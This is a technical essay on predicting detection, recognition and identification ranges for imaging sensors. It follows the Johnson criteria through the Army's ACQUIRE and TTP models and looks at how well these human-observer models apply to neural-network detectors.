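Leachtenauer's main objection is that the size of the whole object may be the wrong thing to measure. In one set of experiments he reviews, observers had to pick out the features that distinguished 16 fighter and attack aircraft from one another. Some aircraft had a large, obvious feature and others only a small one. The resolution needed for identification ranged from 3 to 44 lines across the aircraft (1.5 to 22 cycles). If objects 0.75 metres across varied as much, the example camera would identify the easiest at 250 metres and the hardest at 17 metres.

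The same thing happens with printed letters. In a test of ten capitals of the same size, observers confused F with P 60 times but never confused F with H, L or T. F and P differ only by one short stroke, so anyone who can't see that stroke can't tell them apart, however clear the rest of the letter is.

How well observers can tell aircraft apart also depends on the angle of view. When observers looked at six fighters head-on, 44% of their mistakes were confusions between two American jets, the A-4 and the F-4, both of which have engine intakes above the wing. From the side, the same pair accounted for only 8% of the mistakes. It is therefore better to count the cycles across the feature that separates the object from the likely alternatives. An earlier study by Leachtenauer and a colleague, in which people answered questions about details in aerial photographs, put the number needed at one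 to two cycles.

This changes the estimate for the school camera. Suppose the school has fitted the example camera, and the detail that separates a pistol from a folded snack bag is a barrel 3 centimetres thick. The student must be within 15 metres for the camera to resolve one cycle across the barrel, and within 7.5 metres for two. The student's height and width don't affect these distances. Even these distances assume that a hand isn't covering the barrel.

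Feature-based estimates are also limited, because someone has to name the features in advance. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs object that nobody has developed the idea into a practical way to predict range, because each new set of targets has its own distinguishing details. Naming the features is manageable for a single well-defined pair, such as a pistol and a snack bag, but probably not for everything a driverless car might meet.

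### The observer, and the alarms nobody counted

Johnson's paper gave neither the raw measurements nor a description of the observers. Later work suggests that the omission matters because observers differ. Donohue cites the psychologist Herschel Self, who found that, over dozens of scenes, some people were consistently two to three times faster than others at finding targets. Sjaardema and colleagues describe experiments from 1995 in which military observers tended to react to any stimulus, while civilians waited until they were certain.

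That second finding shows that the threshold problem also applies to human observers. With the same camera, the soldiers will report a target at a greater distance, and will probably also report more things that aren't there. Johnson's procedure could not have revealed this, because the experimenters always showed a real target and asked how far away it could be, so observers never had an empty scene in which to report a false one. His criterion of one cycle for detection therefore comes without a false-alarm rate, and so does any range that a manufacturer calculates from it.

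Donohue was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted to use the criteria in software that told aircrews the range of their sensors. The specification allowed an error of 20% in range. The original averages already varied by about 25%, and Donohue estimated that the required resolution could be off by 100% with partly trained observers, by 200% because of the target's characteristics, and by 250% each because of heavy clutter or a time limit. These figures are rough, but they were enough for Donohue to conclude that the software was highly unlikely to meet its specification without major changes.

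### How four pixels became a rule

Many engineers know Johnson's work only as the rule that detection takes four pixels on target. Sjaardema and colleagues complain that people forget the conditions attached to the rule and then design poor systems.

Detection takes one cycle, or two pixels, across the target, so a square target needs 2 × 2, or four pixels. By the same reasoning, recognition takes 8 × 8, or 64 pixels, and identification takes about 164. Johnson can't have proposed these pixel counts himself, because observers using his image intensifiers saw a continuous picture with no pixels. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, his figures were a rough way of quantifying the problem, and nobody at first expected them to be used outside the Army's Night Vision Equipment Branch. Other groups used them because they needed a method and this one was simple enough to write on a single line.

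Someone who remembers "four pixels" but forgets "across the smallest dimension" can overstate the detection range by a factor of nearly three. If the half-metre-wide adult is treated as a solid rectangle 1.75 metres tall, they cover an area of four pixels in the example camera at 468 metres. But those pixels form a column about one pixel wide, so there is only about half a cycle across the smallest dimension. With Johnson's own figure for the soldier, the curve gives about a 5% chance of detection at that distance and a 50% range of 167 metres.

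The shortcut did less harm with early equipment. In Johnson's time, a tube that could show finer bars generally showed coarser ones more clearly too, so the finest visible bar was a fair guide to the quality of the whole picture. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs argue that this is why the criteria worked at all. In a digital camera, the finest visible bar depends mostly on how closely the pixels are packed. If the maker of the example camera switched to a sensor with 5-micron pixels, the formula would double the detection range to 750 metres. But if the lens already blurs each point of light over 10 microns, the smaller pixels only sample the same blur more finely, and each collects about a quarter as much light, so a person may be no easier to see.

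### What still holds

The order of the tasks is reliable for any one object. In each of the nine rows of Johnson's results, detection took the fewest cycles, followed by orientation, recognition and identification. Identifying a vehicle also includes recognizing its class, so identification can't succeed more often than recognition in the same test. The order may not hold between different objects, because an aircraft with a distinctive shape may be identifiable at a distance where a plain truck can only be detected.

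The gap has also stayed roughly the same size in later work. Across Johnson's nine targets, recognition took between 2.5 and 5 times as many cycles as detection, and identification took between 4.6 and 9.3 times as many. Researchers who repeated the identification test with five tanks in the early 1970s found that it took about 6.5 cycles, almost exactly Johnson's average. Leachtenauer notes, however, that the individual tanks differed by as much as 42%. The Army's later revisions, including the ACQUIRE model of 1990, changed the individual numbers but still required six to eight times as many cycles for identification as for detection.

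Vollmerhausen and Jacobs wrote their report to replace the Johnson criteria with the TTP metric, but they still call the criteria a "reasonable predictor of performance". In their laboratory's experience, the criteria had done better than several more elaborate measures of image quality when each measure's constants stayed the same across experiments. They found the criteria most accurate for comparing similar sensors in similar conditions.

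The ratio between two ranges is also less sensitive to errors than either range alone, because pixel size, focal length and the assumed size of the object all cancel. If the example target is 0.5 metres across instead of 0.75, every range shrinks by a third, but the detection range is still four times the recognition range. Clutter and hard comparisons do change the ratio. Clutter makes detection harder and can bring the two ranges much closer together, mostly by shortening the detection range. A hard comparison, such as pistol against snack bag, shortens the recognition range and widens the gap.

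A buyer who has only a headline detection range can use it to make a first guess at how far away a human observer could recognise or identify the object. Dividing the detection range by four gives the range for a 50% chance of recognition, and dividing by seven gives the range for 90%. For identification, the divisors are about six and eleven. If a supplier quotes 375 metres for detection and 300 for identification from the same camera and lens, the buyer should ask what the system was choosing between.

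## Predicting performance against range with the Night Vision laboratory's models

Dividing a detection range by four gives a recognition range only if the picture is equally good at both distances, and it usually isn't. The air between the camera and the object reduces contrast more as the distance grows. Sensor noise and a dim screen hide part of what is left. The US Army laboratory where Johnson worked, now the Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate (NVESD), has been adding these effects to its range predictions since the 1960s.

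In the late 1960s the Army was preparing to buy thermal sights, which form a picture from heat, for its whole range of weapons. It needed to compare contractors' designs without running a field trial for each one. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) describes the laboratory's solution. A technician pointed the sight at four warm bars and reduced the temperature difference between the bars and their surroundings until an observer could no longer see them, then raised it until they reappeared. Repeating this with finer bars gave a curve of the smallest visible temperature difference for each bar size.

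To predict a range, an engineer took the temperature difference between a tank and the ground behind it, reduced it to allow for the atmosphere, and used the curve to find the finest bars an observer could see at that difference. The engineer then counted how many pairs of these bars, or cycles, fitted across the tank, and used another curve, based on field trials, to convert the cycles into a probability. Ratches and colleagues report that the predicted ranges were within about 20% of those measured in the field. The Army could then replace many expensive field trials with a bench test on the production line.

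ACQUIRE, a 1990 version of this model, sets the 50% point at 0.75 cycles for detection, 1.5 for classification, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. The laboratory's earlier thermal model used 1 for detection, 4 for recognition and 8 for identification. The criteria fell because the method of measurement changed, not because soldiers became better at the job. The early model counted only horizontal detail and usually compared it with the target's smallest dimension. ACQUIRE combines horizontal and vertical detail and uses the square root of the target's area, so the laboratory had to adjust the criteria to keep the predictions in line with its earlier field results.

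An engineer who applies Johnson's cycle counts to the square root of the area therefore mixes two methods. For an adult half a metre wide and 1.75 metres tall, the square root of the area is 0.94 metres, nearly twice the width, so the mistake nearly doubles the predicted range.

### How clutter moves the detection criterion

Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which Schmieder and Weathersby measured clutter by how much the radiance varied across a scene. Observers needed 0.5 cycles for a 50% chance of detection in low clutter and 2.5 cycles in high clutter. The example camera's detection range of 375 metres assumes one cycle, so its range would be 750 metres in low clutter and 150 metres in high clutter.

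In 1998 John Mazz sorted thermal images by eye into four levels of clutter and found a smaller change in the detail observers needed to find the target, from 1.3 cycles in the least cluttered scenes to 2.5 in the most cluttered. False detections also increased with clutter.

Detect05, a 2005 revision of ACQUIRE, combines clutter and contrast in one formula:

*N*50 = 0.75*C* × [(*C*/Δ*T*)² + 1]

*C* is 1 for low clutter and rises to 2.7 for high clutter. Δ*T* combines the average temperature difference between the target and its background with the variation in temperature across the target. The formula gives these criteria for detection:

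| Temperature contrast | Cycles in low clutter | Cycles in high clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 degrees | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 degree | 1.5 | 16.8 |

The last figure is nearly three times the six cycles that ACQUIRE requires for identification. Taken literally, it means observers would not detect such a target until they were close enough to identify it. The formula derives from a correction for camouflaged vehicles, and its extreme values may not be reliable. But it shows how a faint object in a busy scene could have a detection range no longer than its identification range.

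A target's movement helps the observer. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, modellers have traditionally used two-thirds as many cycles for a moving target as for a stationary one. A report of a detection range therefore needs to include whether the person was walking or standing still, as well as what was behind them.

### What the finest visible bar leaves out

Like Johnson's method, ACQUIRE depends only on the finest bars an observer can see, not on how clearly coarser bars show. Suppose two cameras can show bars down to the same size, but one shows coarser detail at twice the contrast. Most people would find it easier to recognise a truck with that camera, yet the Johnson criteria give both the same range.

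The flaw matters most in digital cameras, where the pixel spacing largely sets the finest visible bar. FLIR92, the camera model that the laboratory used alongside ACQUIRE, capped resolution at one cycle per two pixels, even if all coarser detail was very clear. Ratches and colleagues found that FLIR92 typically overstated the performance a camera lost through sampling.

Sharpening software causes a similar problem. It increases the contrast of edges and other detail, which may help an observer recognise the truck from farther away. But if that detail was already visible, the finest visible bar stays the same, and so does the predicted range. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. Their replacement, the TTP metric, counts detail of every size and gives more weight to detail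 that is easier to see.

### The TTP calculation

The laboratory's report on the metric, also by Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, includes data for a sample camera with a 30-centimetre lens and 640 by 480 pixels. The calculation below uses that camera and a vehicle 3.11 metres across, which is the square root of the average visible area of the laboratory's 12 test vehicles. The values for the vehicle's contrast and the clarity of the air are invented.

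The engineer begins with the contrast at the object. This combines the difference in average brightness between the vehicle and its background, Δ*μ*, with the variation in brightness across the vehicle, *σ*, and divides the result by twice the average brightness of the scene, *μ*:

*C*0 = √(Δ*μ*² + *σ*²) / 2*μ*

The formula includes the variation, so a vehicle with the same average brightness as the sand behind it still has some contrast if its wheels are dark and its roof is bright. For a thermal camera, temperature takes the place of brightness. Suppose the contrast is 0.25.

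The atmosphere then reduces the contrast. If each kilometre of air preserves 80% of it, the contrast that reaches a camera 3 kilometres away is 0.25 × 0.8³, or 0.128.

Whether an observer can see that contrast depends on the system's contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which someone using this camera and screen can make out a pattern. The threshold varies with the fineness of the pattern, measured in cycles per milliradian (a milliradian is the angle that covers one metre at a distance of one kilometre). The laboratory starts with published eyesight experiments, in which people try to say which of two fields contains a faint striped pattern, and raises the thresholds measured there to allow for the camera's blur and noise. For the sample camera, the threshold is 0.0035 at 1.5 cycles per milliradian, 0.011 at 4, and 0.13 at 6.5. The vehicle's contrast of 0.128 is far above the threshold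 for coarse detail and about equal to it at 6.5 cycles per milliradian, which is the only point the Johnson calculation uses.

The TTP metric uses all of them:

TTP = ∫ √(*C*/CTF) d*ξ*

Here *C* is the contrast that reaches the camera, CTF is the system's contrast threshold, and *ξ* is the fineness of the detail in cycles per milliradian. The integral covers all values of *ξ* where the contrast exceeds the threshold. At 1.5 cycles per milliradian, the contrast is about 37 times the threshold, so the square root of the ratio is about 6. The square root falls to 3.4 at 4 cycles per milliradian and to 1 at 6.5. Taking the square root limits the weight of extra contrast, so detail at 36 times the threshold counts only twice as much as detail at nine times. The integral comes to about 24.5 cycles per milliradian. The Johnson calculation gives all visible detail the same weight, so its total is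 6.5.

Multiplying the TTP value by the vehicle's size in metres and dividing by its distance in kilometres gives the resolved cycles:

*N* = 3.11 × 24.5 / 3 = 25.4

An observer could make out fewer than seven actual bars across the vehicle at this distance. The rest of the 25 cycles come from the weighting for contrast, so an engineer can't compare TTP cycles directly with Johnson's. Where both methods work well, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs put the ratio of TTP cycles to Johnson's at about 2.7 to 1.

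The last step turns resolved cycles into a probability, with a curve like the one for the Johnson criteria:

*P* = *x*^*E* / (1 + *x*^*E*), where *x* = *N*/V50 and *E* = 1.51 + 0.24*x*

V50 is the number of TTP cycles needed for a 50% chance of success, and it depends on the task. It is 23.3 for identifying one of the 12 test vehicles, so *x* is 1.09 and the probability is 54%. The table repeats the calculation at longer distances, assuming the same detail horizontally and vertically. Detection in low clutter has a V50 of 2.

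| Distance | Contrast at the camera | Finest visible detail (cycles per milliradian) | TTP | Resolved cycles | Detection in low clutter | Identifying one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 0.128 | 6.5 | 24.5 | 25.4 | over 99% | 54% |
| 6 km | 0.066 | 5.9 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 98% | 17% |
| 12 km | 0.017 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 50% | 2% |

Between 3 and 12 kilometres, the finest visible detail falls by only a third, but the TTP value falls by more than two-thirds because everything that remains visible is much fainter. The older method largely does not account for this, so with ACQUIRE's criterion of 0.75 cycles it would give an 84% chance of detection at 12 kilometres instead of 50%.

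According to Ratches and colleagues, the older model predicted that observers could identify targets with a contrast as low as 0.002. The Army had already noticed this problem, so its war game required a contrast of more than 0.02 before a simulated soldier could detect anything. Under that rule, the soldier could not have detected the vehicle at 12 kilometres.

### Tests on soldiers

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs tested the metric on soldiers who had experience with thermal cameras. The soldiers learned to identify the 12 vehicles from 12 angles and had to score at least 95% on clear pictures before taking part. The researchers then blurred the pictures in several ways, reduced their contrast to as little as a tenth of the original, or added noise, sometimes enough to hide the vehicle completely. Each condition used 24 pictures, and an average of 15 soldiers took part in each experiment.

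| | TTP metric | Johnson criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 4.6 | 10 |
| Largest error, in percentage points | 21 | 32 |
| Share of the variation explained (*r*²) | 94% | 72% |

The TTP metric clearly did better, with the same V50 in every condition. The comparison somewhat favours it, though, because the laboratory used these experiments to develop the metric. In a later, fairer test of recognition, soldiers sorted vehicles into tracked armour, wheeled armour and trucks, and the researchers took the V50 of 16.9 from an earlier study instead of fitting it to the new results. The predictions again matched the soldiers' scores closely.

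Noise can greatly reduce identification even when the optics don't change. In another experiment, the researchers simulated pictures lit by a laser, which covers the scene in bright and dark speckles. After correction for guessing and careless mistakes, soldiers identified 81% of the vehicles at a simulated 5 kilometres without speckle, but only 26% with it. Averaging eight speckled pictures raised the score to 65%. The TTP metric explained about 94% of the variation in these results, with a V50 of 28.

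For digital cameras, the laboratory adds a penalty for visible pixel edges, which distract the eye from the object. One experiment compared methods of enlarging a picture from a camera with 256 by 256 pixels, some of which blended neighbouring pixels while others repeated each pixel to make a larger square. The Johnson criteria consistently predicted lower scores than the soldiers achieved. The TTP metric fitted the scores well overall, with a correlation above 0.9, but its predictions were too low at long range.

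The researchers seated those soldiers in a reclined chair to keep their eyes 18 inches from the screen. In a second experiment without the chair, some soldiers leaned back, apparently to see the picture better. Moving away blurs the pixel edges, so an observer who is free to move can do better than the model predicts.

In the test of sharpening, the metric correctly predicted how much sharpening would help, but its predicted scores were too low for low-contrast pictures with little blur. The researchers suspected a flaw in the metric. They repeated the experiment with the pictures swapped, so that those given little blur before now got a lot, and the error disappeared. By chance, the original pictures with little blur had also shown the vehicles' distinguishing features unusually well. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs conclude that "the target is not in the model". The TTP metric measures how good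 a picture is, and V50 has to account for how difficult the comparison is.

### V50 and the gap between the ranges

The report gives these V50 values. All of them exclude success by guessing.

| Task | V50 |
|---|---|
| Detecting a vehicle in low clutter | 2 |
| Detecting a vehicle in moderate clutter | 4.6 |
| Recognising a tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier | 14.5 |
| Recognising tracked armour, wheeled armour or a truck | 16.9 |
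| Identifying one of 9 vehicles | 20.0 |
| Identifying one of 12 vehicles | 23.3 |

At equal image quality, range is inversely proportional to V50. The detection range is therefore about 12 times the range for identifying one of 12 vehicles in low clutter, and about five times that range in moderate clutter. These ratios are a reasonable guide over a few hundred metres of clear air, where little contrast is lost. A system that detects something at 375 metres in low clutter would support this kind of identification at about 32 metres.

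The ratio of detection range to identification range shrinks over longer distances. In the worked example, the observer has an even chance of detecting the vehicle at 12 kilometres in low clutter and of identifying it at about 3.2 kilometres, a ratio of less than four to one. The air has removed most of the contrast at 12 kilometres, so detection loses more range than identification does. Haze can therefore make a supplier's two ranges look closer together without making identification any easier. In moderate clutter, the detection range falls to about 8.4 kilometres and the ratio to 2.6 to one.

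Somerville (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM)*, found a similar effect. NV-IPM, released in 2013, is the laboratory's current software. It combines four older programs, for thermal cameras, ordinary cameras, image-intensifier cameras and night-vision goggles, and includes the TTP metric. Somerville modelled a dark brown vehicle against desert sand, using V50 values of 2 for detection, 9 for recognition and 13 for identification. In direct sunlight, the ranges for 90% success were about 8.5, 3.6 and 2.9 kilometres. The detection range was about three times the identification range, although the V50 values differ by a factor of 6.5. Under a full moon, the probability of success was zero at every distance in the model, even for detection.

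Somerville's V50 for identification is also little more than half the 23.3 in the 2004 report. The laboratory has since revised the values. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor, 2007) recalculated them from new recognition and identification experiments. At equal image quality, replacing 23.3 with 13 would increase the predicted range by nearly 80%. A modelled range is therefore hard to check unless the supplier states the V50, the experiment it came from and the version of the model.

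### Correcting for guesses

An observer who can't see anything will still name the right vehicle about one time in 12 if there are 12 to choose from. The laboratory removes these lucky answers before it calculates V50:

corrected score = (measured score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With three classes, such as tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier, a random guess is right one third of the time. Correcting for chance turns a measured score of 50% into (0.5 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 25%. With two classes, a random guess is right half the time, so the same score becomes zero.

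The older criteria did not correct for guessing. Engineers traditionally used one to two cycles for telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, although guessing alone gives the right answer 50% of the time. For tanks, trucks and personnel carriers, the correction raises V50 from 8.1 to 14.5, which reduces the predicted range by 44% at equal image quality. For the 12 vehicles, where guesses are seldom right, it raises V50 only from 21.2 to 23.3.

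The laboratory also corrects for careless mistakes. Some soldiers identified every vehicle in clear pictures, but the average for a group levelled off at about 90%, even with rest breaks and prizes for the best scores. The researchers could not link the remaining errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation, and they do not know whether soldiers make as many in the field. The model normally leaves these errors out. To predict what a tester would actually record, an engineer has to put both corrections back:

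expected score = model probability × (0.9 − chance) + chance

At 12 kilometres in the worked example, the model gives a 2% chance of identifying the vehicle, but a tester would record about 10% correct answers, most of them lucky guesses. At very short range the model approaches 100%, but the tester would record about 90%. A safety case that relies on a modelled 98% chance of identification therefore assumes a success rate that trained soldiers, as a group, did not reach with good pictures.

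### "At what range can I identify a T72?"

The analysts can't use this model to answer their question about the T-72 without a V50, and to set one, someone first has to specify what the tank could be mistaken for.

The 12-vehicle set includes the T-72, two older Russian tanks that resemble it (the T-55 and T-62), and two self-propelled guns that look alike (the American M109 and the Russian 2S3). Removing the T-55, T-62 and M109 leaves the 9-vehicle set and lowers V50 from 23.3 to 20.0. At equal image quality, this increases the identification range by about 17%. In the worked example, which uses the same T-72 and camera for both sets, the chance of a correct identification at 3 kilometres rises from 54% to 61%.

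Even when the alternatives are named, the result is an average for the set. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give an example in which three observers try to identify three vehicles. One gets all three right, another gets two and the last gets one, so the probability of identification is six out of nine, or 67%. The T-72 might be the vehicle that everyone recognised or the one that caused all the mistakes, and the model can't predict which.

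One easy comparison can also inflate an average. Trucks look very different from tanks and personnel carriers, which look much more alike. In a test with all three, correct answers about trucks raise the score, so the range for telling a tank from a personnel carrier is shorter than the average suggests. The laboratory's later set of tracked armour, wheeled armour and trucks avoids this problem because an earlier experiment had found the three classes equally hard to tell apart.

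A supplier could use the same effect to make a system look better. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs plan a hypothetical field test with eight vehicles, but leave out a truck and a Humvee because those two are too unlike the six tracked vehicles. Including them would raise the identification score without helping anyone tell the other six apart.

V50 depends on the kind of image as well as the set of objects. In the report's experiments, the same 12 vehicles had a fitted V50 of 20.8 in thermal images and 28 in visible-light images.

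### Detection criteria and false alarms

The low V50 of 2 for detection depends on the second, zoomed-in look that observers had in the laboratory's search experiments. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs warn that "the low cycle criteria are associated with a high false alarm rate".

Ratches and colleagues describe the field trials behind the earlier model differently. The experimenters told observers to respond only when they were very confident, and false alarms were extremely rare. Both accounts come from the same laboratory, and each may be right about its own experiments. A cautious observer and one who checks every warm spot are doing different tasks, even though both tasks count as detection in the model.

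Like the Johnson criteria, the model gives no false-alarm rate for a predicted range. The correction for guessing doesn't provide one, because it applies only when observers choose from a fixed list. A person searching a field can mistake any number of bushes for targets, and V50 doesn't constrain that number.

Sampling can increase false alarms without changing the detection criterion. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs recall that observers using early thermal cameras with coarse vertical sampling raised more false alarms but did not need more cycles to detect a real target. A buyer who compared two such cameras by their predicted detection ranges would not have seen the difference in false alarms.

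### Limits of the models

These models work best for comparing cameras, which is what the Army designed them for. If two cameras view the same target through the same air and against the same clutter, an error in V50 affects both predictions, so the better camera will usually still rank higher. The Army also uses the models to simulate battles, where an average over many soldiers and vehicles is often enough, but an average is not enough to support a safety claim about one kind of object at one site.

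The soldiers in the experiments had studied the vehicles and passed a test on them. A security guard looking at an unfamiliar object on a small screen hasn't had that preparation and may do worse. The model has no setting for training, motivation or fatigue. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs recommend averaging over 10 to 20 observers and a group of similar targets to match its predictions.

NV-IPM also has no built-in way to account for clutter. Somerville suggests that the user increase V50 by an estimated amount, which leaves one of the largest influences on detection range to the user's judgement. Somerville also found that the software often overpredicts performance with sharpening filters, so the TTP metric's success in the laboratory does not guarantee good predictions for every kind of image processing.

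V50 is the hardest number to obtain. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs write that experiment is the only objective way to find it. An expert can estimate it for a new set of vehicles by comparing the set with ones the laboratory has already tested, but that works only if the new task resembles an old one. The laboratory has since extended its criteria beyond vehicles in open country. *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations* (Hixson, Miller and Mazz, 2017) presents new criteria for people and urban settings.

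A school that wanted a V50 for telling pistols from snack bags would probably have to run its own experiment. It would need pictures of both objects held by many people in many positions, degraded to represent different distances, and a group of trained reviewers to judge them. The result would apply to those reviewers and not to the software that sends them the alerts, because the TTP calculation depends on the contrast threshold of the human eye.

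## Applying human-observer models to neural networks

The school could still use part of the TTP calculation for its alert software. Blur, haze, noise and pixel sampling affect the picture in the same way whether a guard or a neural network examines it. An engineer can therefore use the Army's model to calculate the camera's image quality at each distance, leaving out the model's predictions of human performance.

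The later steps of the human-observer model describe a person looking at a screen. A network has no eye or display, so it has no direct counterpart to the model's contrast threshold. V50 reflects the training of the soldiers who took the Army's tests. A network's training images take the place of the soldiers' training, and a software update can change the range even if the camera stays the same. In the model's final curve, success falls smoothly as the image gets worse, which is roughly true of people but may not be true of a network.

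Networks also have steps that the human models leave out. Many detectors shrink each frame to a fixed size before processing it. If the software shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the example camera's 0.75-metre target at 120 metres goes from about six pixels tall to about two. That is roughly the height it would have at 360 metres in the full frame. An engineer who counted pixels at the sensor would overstate the range by a factor of three.

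Combining frames can also make a network more accurate. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026) describes a network that locates objects in video from a car's cameras. Its mean average precision rose from 37% to 47%, without retraining, when it processed 32 moments together (about two seconds of video) instead of 2. V50 does not include this benefit because the soldiers in the Army's identification experiments saw only still pictures.

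### A pixel rule for software

As of 2023, studies of recognition software suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a tank-sized vehicle should cover 50 to 70 pixels for detection, 150 for classification, 250 for recognition and 350 for identification.

These counts measure area, so a vehicle twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. If we take 60 as the middle of the detection figures, the detection range is √(350/60), or about 2.4, times the identification range. Johnson's averages give a ratio of 6.4, and the TTP metric gives about 12 in low clutter.

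The table applies the rule to the example camera and a square target 0.75 metres on each side, which covers (750/*R*)² pixels at *R* metres. This target is much smaller than a tank, so the ranges only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Task | Pixels of area | Range under the pixel rule | Range under Johnson's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50 to 70 | 97 m (at 60 pixels) | 375 m |
| Classification | 150 | 61 m | – |
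| Recognition | 250 | 47 m | 94 m |
| Identification | 350 | 40 m | 59 m |

The identification range falls by a third, but the detection range falls by three-quarters. At 375 metres the target covers four pixels, and the software rule requires about 15 times as many. That is about as many pixels for detection as Johnson's criteria require for recognition, possibly because the Army's observers could zoom in on anything promising before deciding, while software often has to decide from a single image.

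A buyer needs to know which rule a supplier used. Dividing a Johnson detection range by six gives a reasonable first guess at the identification range. Dividing the 97 metres in the table by six gives 16 metres, but the rule used for that figure gives an identification range of 40 metres.

The rule is of little use on its own, because "adequate" could mean success 50% or 90% of the time. Johnson's observers needed 1.75 times as many cycles to go from 50% to 90%, or about three times the area in pixels. That difference is larger than the one between the rule's figures for classification and identification. The rule also doesn't specify a false-alarm rate or which objects must be told apart, so 350 pixels may be plenty for telling a tank from a pickup truck but too few for telling a T-72 from a T-62.

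### People and networks on poor images

If networks and people found the same images difficult, and differed only somewhat in the level of difficulty at which they failed, an engineer could keep the human models and adjust V50. Researchers have tested versions of this idea for at least two decades. *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection in nonurban forward-looking infrared* (2005) compared people with a detection algorithm that the Army's night-vision laboratory used as a benchmark. It used ROC curves, which account for false alarms as well as hits.

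Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019), in *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the satellite lens focal length at which neural networks recognise sites best. They took 1,000 satellite images of each of 35 kinds of site, such as solar farms and race tracks, and simulated how each image would look at different focal lengths. A longer focal length shows finer detail but delivers less light to each pixel, so the image is noisier. Of the four networks they trained and tested on the simulated images, three did best at 0.5 metres and the fourth at 0.6. A standard equation for how much a human analyst can make out peaked at a longer focal length, so a designer who followed it would have accepted more noise than was best for the networks.

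No people took part in that experiment, and Jaffe and colleagues applied the equation to lenses outside the range it was meant for. The best lens also varied with the object, from 0.3 metres for swimming pools to 0.8 for solar farms. Still, the four networks agreed closely, which suggested that engineers might one day write a similar equation for software.

In *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization in Near Infrared and Long Wave* (2024), eleven people looked at 150 near-infrared and thermal images taken from a vehicle and clicked on every tower they could find. The fitted V50 was 5.5 for near infrared and 6.7 for thermal, compared with 4.6 for detecting a vehicle in moderate clutter. The observers missed some towers that the model predicted they would almost certainly find, apparently because of nearby telephone poles and lamp posts.

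The researchers concluded that software could outperform people at long range in thermal images. They found so little published information on how detectors perform at different ranges that they had to use their own earlier detector, trained on limited data, for the comparison. They also ignored false alarms in the human test, so it can't show whether people or software would mistake fewer lamp posts for towers.

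Groth, Fux and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result for face recognition, where people still outperformed networks at large distances and through turbulent air. A single correction factor for turning human ranges into machine ranges would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

*Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) cites tests of 30 networks on more than 30,000 distorted images, which found a substantial gap between how people judge image quality and how it affects machines. The images that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for networks. According to *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), removing fine detail from the images just before the test made most networks' mistakes much more like people's, apparently because the networks had been responding to detail that people use little. A tester who asks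 colleagues to pick difficult images for a range test may therefore miss the ones that are difficult for the software.

Networks can also fail more abruptly than people. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a standard network's accuracy dropped sharply as the researchers blurred the pictures, while people's declined gradually. A network whose training imitated the development of human vision roughly followed the human results. With severe noise, blur or bad weather, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network. Abrupt failure therefore depends partly on how a network is trained, and a designer can reduce it.

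*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested how well detectors find ships in poor images when they have been trained on images of the same quality. The researchers used satellite pictures containing more than 24,000 ships to simulate coarser, blurrier and noisier cameras, and trained three small detectors separately for each simulated camera. Small and moderate losses of image quality did not make performance collapse suddenly. Performance was worst when severe blur and noise were combined.

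Increasing the width of each pixel on the ground from one metre to two halves the number of pixels across a ship, as doubling the distance would. On Johnson's curve, that would reduce an observer's chance of success from 50% to 11%. The same change lowered the average precision of one detector, YOLOv5s, by a mean of only 6.7 percentage points, from scores mostly between 33% and 41%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because average precision pools small boats with ore carriers, and a large ship can still have more than enough pixels across it for detection after losing half of them. But the result doesn't support using Johnson's curve to predict how a detector's score will fall.

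The study also casts doubt on whether one V50 would work for a network. The TTP metric works for people because the same V50 holds whether blur or noise degrades the image. With one-metre pixels, severe blur harmed YOLOv5s more than the noise did, but with two-metre pixels the detector became very sensitive to noise. Another detector, NanoDet, scored 26.3% at one signal-to-noise ratio and 29.6% at about half that ratio. The researchers trained each detector only once per condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

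### Distances missing from the training data

The effect of training is especially clear in thermal images. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, used videos from the Army's night-vision laboratory in which vehicles drive in circles in a desert at set distances from the camera. They trained a detector to find and name four vehicles at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kilometres. On other images from those distances, its mean average precision was 99.6%. At 3 kilometres, which was not in the training data, it was 37.7%. The standard detector they had modified fell from 99.4% to 26.3%.

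On Johnson's curve, an observer who succeeded 90% of the time at 2.5 kilometres would still succeed about 80% of the time at 3 kilometres, which is only a fifth farther.

The vehicles were within the camera's range. In another comparison, Safdar and colleagues trained and tested the detector at 5 kilometres, and it scored 99.5% by night and 88.3% by day. The vehicles' smaller size is probably not the whole explanation either, because the training included copies of the images shrunk by up to 30%, which is more than vehicles would shrink between 2.5 and 3 kilometres. The background also changed with distance, and the vehicles lost some of their visible structure.

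The 99.6% probably overstates the detector's performance even at the distances it covers. The database has one video of each vehicle at each distance by day and one by night, so the training and test images came from the same videos and many must be nearly identical. The score also combines finding a vehicle, drawing a box that fits it and naming it. At 3 kilometres the detector found and correctly named 44% of the vehicles, and about half of its reports were correct. The T-72 scored 62.2% and the pickup truck 16.3%. Safdar and colleagues did not measure how the false-alarm rate changed with these results.

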